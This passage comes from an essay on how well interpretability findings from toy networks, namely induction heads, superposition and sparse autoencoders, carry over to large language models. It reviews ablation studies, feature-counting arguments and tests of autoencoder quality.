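| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Olsson and colleagues extended their argument from small models to large ones because every measurement looked alike. Models of all sizes went through the same abrupt change, gained about the same amount of in-context learning, and formed induction heads. Olsson and colleagues asked why, if the mechanism changed with size, there was no sign of it. They rated this argument as only an analogy and urged caution. Larger models have more heads, so other combinations of heads might form at the same time and together matter more than induction heads.

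"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also reports heads in a 40-layer model that copied random sequences and did more abstract tasks. One matched words in English, French and German sentences with the same meaning. Another, given lines such as "July bird: 0" and "January kiwi: 1", looked for earlier lines with the same combination of categories and put about 65% of its attention on the correct ones. This makes it plausible that induction heads do more than copy text, but a few examples can't show how much of a large model's in-context learning comes from induction heads.

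### Copying carried over

Later researchers could check the separate steps in larger models. The step that carried over best was a head attending to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) scored heads in eight small open language models for this behaviour on repeated random text. Each model's best head scored between 0.87 and 0.98, compared with about 0.01 for a random head.

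The same experiments also showed that MLPs are important for copying. In the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters, removing the best induction head lowered a measure of copying by 1.41, while removing the MLP in the same layer lowered it by 2.16. Heads alone therefore don't explain copying in these models, although the MLP may only prepare information that later parts of the model need. The MLP was an obvious difference to check by Steel's method, because the original two-layer toy had none.

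The step before the induction head can also differ between models. Olsson and colleagues report that some induction heads in GPT-2 seem to find the right token in a different way. When "Ada" appears again, an earlier head looks up the position of the first "Ada". The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends to the token there. GPT-2 can do this because it stores positions in a form that the models in their main study didn't use.

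The two circuits do the same job by different means, as the animals do with phenol. The name "induction head" can hide such differences, because Olsson and colleagues define the heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. A high score on this test is therefore good evidence that a head copies patterns, but only weak evidence that it uses the two-layer mechanism.

Even in the two-layer case, researchers are still revising the description of the mechanism. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that the circuit can do more than match exact repetitions. Suppose "Lovelace" has followed "Ada" twice and "Byron" has followed it once. Strict counting would give them probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, and every other word zero. When the circuit's attention is less sharply focused, it also gives some weight to partial matches and to words that appeared elsewhere in the text. Older statistical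 language models used similar methods to avoid giving new combinations a probability of zero. Steel's procedure starts from the mechanism in the model, so a mistake or omission in describing that mechanism will affect every later comparison.

Induction heads still have a clear role in larger models when the order of items matters. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) found that removing heads with high induction scores made models worse at recalling lists in order, and did more damage than removing random heads. This fits the original circuit well, because recalling a list in order means finding the current item and producing the one that came after it.

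### Learning from examples did not

Many people use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, in which a model works out a task from a few examples in its prompt. Olsson and colleagues instead measured how much a model's loss falls over the course of a text. They chose this measure because it is more general, and they expected it to correlate with few-shot learning on average.

Copying can't fully explain few-shot learning. After the examples "France: Paris" and "Japan: Tokyo", a model should complete "Peru:" with "Lima". Neither "Peru" nor "Lima" appears in the examples, so a head has no earlier "Lima" to copy. The model has to recognize that the task is to name capitals, then name the capital of a new country.

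*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identified heads that carry information about the task itself. Researchers average the outputs of these heads over many prompts for one task to make a *function vector*, and adding this vector to the activations can make a model perform the task without useful examples. To identify the heads, researchers shuffle the answers in the examples, so that France might go with Tokyo, and then replace one head's output with its average output on correct prompts. The head's score is

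probability of the right answer with the replacement − probability without it

Some of the highest-scoring heads in the language model GPT-J behaved like induction heads on random repeated text, but others did not.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 open models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They replaced the output of the highest-scoring heads with an average output and measured how well the models did on 19 few-shot tasks. At first, removing induction heads appeared to hurt few-shot learning more than removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads hurt it even more, especially in larger models.

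The two types of head also overlap. The top function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90% to 95% of all heads, and the top induction heads had similarly high function-vector scores, although in seven of the models no head ranked in the top 2% for both. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the experiment, removing induction heads but sparing the top function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this now damaged few-shot learning about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did substantial damage.

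In models above about 345 million parameters, however, removing induction heads affected loss across a text more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap shrank as models grew. The evidence therefore supports the claim of Olsson and colleagues better for loss across a text, which they measured, than for few-shot learning.

The overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads may explain why other researchers reached a different conclusion. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) cites experiments by Crosbie and Shutova, who found that removing the top induction heads made models much worse at a range of in-context tasks. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that such effects came from the induction heads that also behave like function-vector heads.

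These ablations may still underestimate how much induction heads contribute, because the function-vector heads left in place also had fairly high induction scores and could have taken over some of the copying. Removing more heads at once doesn't fully solve this redundancy problem when the same head can do both jobs.

Olsson and colleagues followed Steel's advice in one respect by comparing small and large models at a late stage, the improvement in predictions across a text. But few-shot learning in larger models relies on heads that contribute much less to that improvement, so this comparison could not reveal the difference, as Howick and colleagues feared. Researchers had to measure few-shot learning directly to find it.

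The timing of events in training was also misleading. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the same time. Function-vector heads appeared only around step 16,000, and accuracy kept improving after that. Someone who looked only at when accuracy began to rise would have credited induction heads with all of the improvement.

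Many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, and Yin and Steinhardt never saw a head change in the opposite direction. They suggest that induction heads help a model develop the more complex mechanism that later replaces them. If so, the two-layer circuit remains important for explaining how a larger model acquires few-shot learning, but not how the finished model does it. Researchers could test this by preventing induction heads from forming and checking whether function-vector heads still appear.

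### Depth and descent

Testing only the 70-million-parameter model would not have revealed the problem, since the two types of head mattered about equally there. Yin and Steinhardt found it by comparing models of many sizes. Differences other than size also matter. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), Kapl, Maile and colleagues repeated the ablations on three models based on the same 3-billion-parameter design, all trained on the same text in the same order. One had 36 separate layers from the start. Another began with four layers and grew during training by copying blocks of them. The third used one block of layers twice in each pass, so it had fewer separate weights.

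In all three models, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot learning more than removing induction heads did. But the grown and looped models depended more on induction heads than the standard model did, both for few-shot learning and for predicting later tokens. A researcher who knew only a model's size and training data could therefore misjudge how much it relies on induction heads. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the mechanism as more complex in larger models but based on the same core principle. That is a fair description of copying, but it omits how much copying's importance can vary with the task and with how developers build the model.

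Unlike separately trained networks, the grown model was also built from a small network by copying layers. Kapl and colleagues traced its 12 strongest induction heads back through the copying. Ten came from two heads in the original four-layer network that already behaved like induction heads before the first copying. Someone who had studied the four-layer network could therefore have predicted induction heads in the larger model without looking for them there. However, the function-vector heads, which mattered most for few-shot learning, developed later, so a study of the early network could easily have missed them.

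None of the models in these two sets of ablations had more than seven billion parameters. Yin and Steinhardt's trend suggests that few-shot learning in frontier models depends even less on pure induction heads, but the experiments on growth and looping are a reason not to rely on size alone. On Steel's account, researchers could check this without understanding a whole frontier model. They could remove its induction heads while sparing its function-vector heads, do the reverse, and measure few-shot learning each time. Few researchers outside the companies that hold the weights could run this test.

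## Evidence that links the superposition model to language models

Researchers could test claims about induction heads by removing those heads from larger models. Superposition is harder to test because it concerns all the features in a layer, and nobody has a complete list of a language model's features. Most of the evidence is therefore indirect, and much of it bears on only one part of what people mean by superposition.

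### Link uncertainty

How much people can learn about a target from a model depends on how much evidence connects the two. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty" and argues that it limits understanding more than a model's complexity or opacity does. Schelling's model of segregation is simple enough to run with coins on a checkerboard, but when he introduced it, nobody had evidence that mild preferences had segregated real cities. Researchers later found limited evidence of this, and people could then explain more with the same model.

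Sullivan also compares three equally opaque neural networks. The first identifies skin cancer from photographs of moles. Doctors already know a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so the network can help them understand why a mole needs a biopsy. The second predicts illnesses from medical records, but had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected the reason was that doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, which suggests that the network was partly tracking doctors' decisions. The third classifies people's sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Its developers took its accuracy as support for a theory about prenatal hormones, although the network also relied on grooming and the conventions of profile pictures.

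Sullivan has since proposed that when opaque models fail to provide understanding, it is because of a failed idealization, not a failure to represent. Sullivan leaves open exactly what counts as failure, but one reasonable reading is that an idealization fails when it distorts something that makes a difference to the question at hand. On that reading, the superposition model's assumption that every feature has a single direction could fail for someone asking what form features take, but be harmless for someone asking whether a layer stores more features than it has dimensions.

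These ideas don't fit toy networks perfectly. Sullivan was writing about opaque networks used as models of diseases or faces, whereas here the model is a toy network that researchers understand well and the target is the opaque network. Researchers can also experiment on the target directly, which should make link uncertainty easier to reduce. But they often look for features with a sparse autoencoder, which is itself a simplified model of a language model's activations and needs separate evidence linking it to the language model.

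Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, objects that machine-learning models already have an empirical link to the world, because they find real dependencies in data. In Jensen's view, people instead lack knowledge of the causal mechanisms behind those dependencies. This is true of many autoencoder results. For example, an item in the autoencoder's list (a latent) may reliably accompany French text without anyone knowing whether the language model uses it. By contrast, researchers understand the superposition model's mechanism but don't know how far it applies.

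A model can have a real empirical link to the wrong target. *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity* (Sullivan 2022) describes a network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as low-risk, which was accurate because of how hospitals already treated them. But researchers also wanted to use the network to plan treatment, and the rating was misleading for that.

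### Three claims that people test together

Research on superposition in language models often tests three claims at once:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| A layer represents more features than it has dimensions | A count of separately readable features that exceeds the number of dimensions | Neurons that respond to several features |
| Each feature is a single direction | Changes along one direction that alter the feature, and nothing else, wherever it occurs | A direction that predicts the feature on some inputs |
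| Sparse autoencoders recover the features | Latents that match features people have identified in some other way | Latents that are easy to describe |

Any of these claims could be true without the others. Features might outnumber dimensions even if some features take up a plane or a curve. A sparse autoencoder can learn the wrong latents when there is no superposition, as it did in the toy model of feature absorption.

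### Counting features

Polysemantic neurons first led people to suspect superposition, but random starting weights can also put several features on one neuron by chance, even when the network has enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Lecomte and colleagues studied this effect in 2023. Shi and colleagues explain that training can preserve this accidental sharing if it includes noise or a penalty that favours sparse activity.

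Such accidents could be common even when a network has many more neurons than features. Suppose each of 1,000 features lands on one of 10,000 neurons at random. There are 499,500 pairs of features, and each pair has a 1 in 10,000 chance of landing on the same neuron. About 50 pairs would therefore share a neuron, while more than 9,000 neurons would have no feature at all. With 100,000 neurons, about five pairs would still share. A researcher who found these shared neurons could easily conclude, wrongly, that the network had too few neurons to give each feature its own.

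Some apparent polysemanticity may not involve separate features either. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that when a neuron activates for several concepts, the inputs may share a word form. For example, a neuron that activates for both river banks and high-street banks may be detecting the word "bank".

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, looked for stronger evidence in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained probes that could use only a few neurons to detect more than 100 features. The clearest signs of superposition came from 21 compound terms, such as "social security", that mean something different from their separate words. Many single neurons could distinguish "social security" from phrases containing just one of the two words, but they also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases.

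Adding the activations of three such neurons from the same layer separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other word combination the researchers observed. This works because the neurons respond to few other phrases in common. If each neuron had an activation of 1 for every phrase it responds to, the sum would be 3 for "social security" and 1 for a phrase that activated only one of them.

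Phrases are also well suited to superposition. In the toy model, two features in opposite directions cause errors only when both are active. Only one two-word phrase can end at each position in a text, so the features for two such phrases should not be active together. Properties of a whole passage, such as being in French, seemed to have neurons of their own. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these properties are important enough to justify a whole neuron. This division between rare phrases and broad properties resembles the toy model's results more than it resembles a random assignment of features to neurons.

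They also worked out that if a layer recovers many phrases from superposition, its neurons should have large input weights and strongly negative biases, so that they stay off unless the input matches well. Early layers showed this pattern far more than later ones. The result is encouraging, but a neuron that detects a pair of words needs a negative bias even without superposition, since it must stay off when only one of them is present.

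Another explanation for the three neurons is that the feature they identify together is a combination of simpler ones. For example, a model could identify a living female footballer with one neuron for living people, one for women and one for football. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that probes can't easily distinguish this from superposition. They also didn't check whether a layer held more readable features than it had neurons.

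In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained much larger sparse autoencoders on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's leading models at the time. The largest had about 34 million latents, of which roughly 12 million were ever active. Some responded to code vulnerabilities, others to flattery or deception. When the researchers fixed selected latents at chosen values, the model's output changed in ways that matched the latents' descriptions. According to Shi and colleagues, the published examples were selected successes, and Templeton's team set the strength of each change by hand.

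Twelve million latents far outnumber the layer's dimensions, but their number isn't a count of features. Makelov and colleagues showed why with artificial data that had two true features, each producing a round cloud of points in 100 dimensions. They compared the best possible autoencoder with two latents against one with 1,000 latents that they built at random. The larger one had the lower loss over a wide range of penalties. An autoencoder can therefore lower its loss by splitting a feature into hundreds of pieces, even if the feature has no finer parts. Google's Gemma Scope paper likewise warned that 30 million latents would not establish 30 million features.

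Mathematics gives some idea of how many features could fit. Suppose there are d possible features and at most k are active at once. A single linear readout that works for every such combination needs roughly

k² log d

dimensions. A method that searches for the smallest set of active features needs only about

k log(d/k)

For a million features with 10 active, these come to about 1,400 and 115, ignoring constant factors and any allowance for error. Doubling the number of active features roughly quadruples the first figure and roughly doubles the second. A layer with a few thousand dimensions could therefore hold far more features than dimensions if few are active at once. Nobody has measured how many features are typically active in a language model, because that too requires a list of the model's features.

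Probes can also make the count too low. If two rare features share one dimension as opposites, no linear probe can explain more than half of the variation in either of them. When each is either present or absent, a readout with a ReLU explains a share of

1 − p/(1 − p)

where p is the probability that a feature is active. At p = 0.01, this is 99%. A researcher who relied on linear probes might conclude that the layer did not represent either feature properly.

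The best evidence so far that a language model represents more features than it has dimensions comes from the model's last matrix, where Liu and colleagues used the tokens as a ready-made list of features. For a middle layer, researchers could make such a list from phrases. Pythia 70M has 2,048 neurons in each layer, so they could test whether a single decoder can read all of 5,000 common phrases from one layer. They would need to run the same test on an untrained copy, because Hänni and colleagues proved that a wide enough layer with random weights already makes pairs of features readable. They would also need to change the activations for individual phrases to find out whether the model uses them.

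### Circles and curves

Engels and colleagues found evidence against the claim that every feature is a single direction. In GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B, the activations for the days of the week lie on a circle within a plane, and so do those for the months. To test whether language models use these circles, they gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. They replaced only the circular part of a layer's activations with the corresponding part from another question. This had most of the effect of replacing all of the layer's activations, which is good evidence that the plane carries information the models use to answer.

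Finding a circle in a model doesn't show that the model can use it to answer questions. GPT-2 Small has clear circles, but it answered only 8 of 49 questions about days and 10 of 144 about months correctly. Random guessing would get 7 and 12 right on average.

The circles are also consistent with a day of the week being either one two-dimensional feature or several one-dimensional ones. Prieto and colleagues produced a circle by compressing 12 correlated features, each with its own direction, so both descriptions fit the same points.

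Other work from 2026 suggests that some features are harder to describe as single directions. One group found that a language model doing a counting task represented the count as a position along a curve. Bhalla and colleagues tested five kinds of sparse autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B, using concepts such as years, colours and temperatures. The autoencoders used far more latents for each concept than the number of dimensions it occupied. Many latents covered only a small part of a curve. Among the latents for years, some responded to the decade and others to the final digit.

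This also affects the count of features. If an autoencoder covers a curve in three dimensions with 20 latents, it will look as if 20 features share three dimensions, which is what people expect from superposition. Some of the millions of latents in Claude 3 Sonnet could have arisen this way. But a layer could also store thousands of circles and curves in planes that overlap slightly, which would still be superposition in a broader sense. The superposition model's assumption that each feature is a single direction therefore fails when researchers use it to count or name features, but its explanation of why a network would let representations overlap could still be correct.

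### What sparse autoencoders find

People often judge an autoencoder by whether a language model can use a written description of a latent to predict when it will be active. Heap and colleagues found similar scores for trained and untrained transformers, and later retitled their paper *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) to emphasize this test. Like the asthma patients' ratings, the scores may reflect something real, such as regularities in the text, but that isn't what researchers wanted to learn about.

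Human judgement has a similar weakness. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed people sets of sentences that most strongly activated individual coordinates of BERT, an early language model. People found a pattern in 80% of these sets and in 82% of the sets for random directions, but in only 14% of sets of randomly chosen sentences.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) takes a different approach, keeping the trained language model but preventing parts of the autoencoder from learning. Some versions kept random directions throughout training, and others could move only slightly away from them. Shi and colleagues give these scores:

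| Test | Fully trained autoencoder | Frozen or nearly frozen directions |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting activity from a description | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one attribute of a subject | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The restricted versions still learned their other weights, so they aren't entirely random. But if random directions can score 0.87, a score of 0.90 is very weak evidence that the trained directions are the language model's own.

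More demanding tests do show a difference. Karvonen and colleagues trained transformers to predict moves in chess games, where the correct state of the board is known at every point. They could reconstruct the board from the best autoencoders' latents with a score of 0.85, compared with 0.01 when the transformer had random weights. The autoencoders had therefore found information that the transformer acquired in training. However, linear probes trained with labels reached 0.98, so labels made much of what the transformer represented easier to find.

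Makelov and colleagues also tried to control how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". They changed a few latents to try to make the model answer as if the names had been different. This worked much worse with frozen random directions than with trained ones.

Researchers have also compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods on practical tasks. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that linear probes were better than sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful intent in prompts that differed from the training examples. The team then lowered the priority of its autoencoder research. Kantamneni and colleagues tested conditions in which autoencoders might help, including scarce data and incorrect labels. Ordinary linear classifiers did better on average in every condition, although autoencoders did better on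 some datasets.

Wu and colleagues compared methods of steering Gemma 2 models towards 500 concepts. They scored each method from 0 to 2 on a combination of fluency, adherence to the instruction and presence of the concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894. Adding the difference between average activations with and without the concept scored 0.239, and steering with autoencoder latents scored 0.165.

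Jørgensen and Hansen replied in 2026 that much of this gap came from choosing the wrong latents. When they replaced the automatic descriptions with labels based on known examples, autoencoder steering came close to a method that fine-tunes the language model, though prompting was still better. The original result therefore partly depended on how good the descriptions were. The tasks also used concepts named in advance, so they did not test the main attraction of an autoencoder, which is that it can suggest concepts nobody thought to look for.

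These practical failures bear on the claim about recovery, and they make it harder to use autoencoders as evidence for the other two claims. They are not direct evidence against superposition, because a layer could hold millions of features in overlapping directions that autoencoders recover badly. A good autoencoder score, in turn, would not show that features outnumber dimensions.

Newer designs have fixed some of the known errors. A Matryoshka autoencoder orders its latents and requires each of several nested groups, such as the first few and the first few hundred, to reconstruct the activations on its own. A general latent then can't leave gaps for more specific ones to fill. In Gemma 2 2B, this reduced the measured rate of absorption for first letters from 0.49 to 0.05. But *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that any autoencoder that has to be both accurate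 and sparse can split or merge features that often occur together. This includes uncorrelated features, since two independent features that are each active half the time will occur together in a quarter of inputs.

Artificial data can also give a misleading ranking of these designs. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* includes a test with 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, all active equally often. An autoencoder that keeps a fixed number of latents active recovered 99.9% of the directions, while the Matryoshka design recovered 0.03%, or about one direction. The Matryoshka design is meant to handle general and specific features, which the test data lacked. Choosing an autoencoder for Gemma by this test would have meant rejecting the Matryoshka design, which nearly eliminated absorption in that model.
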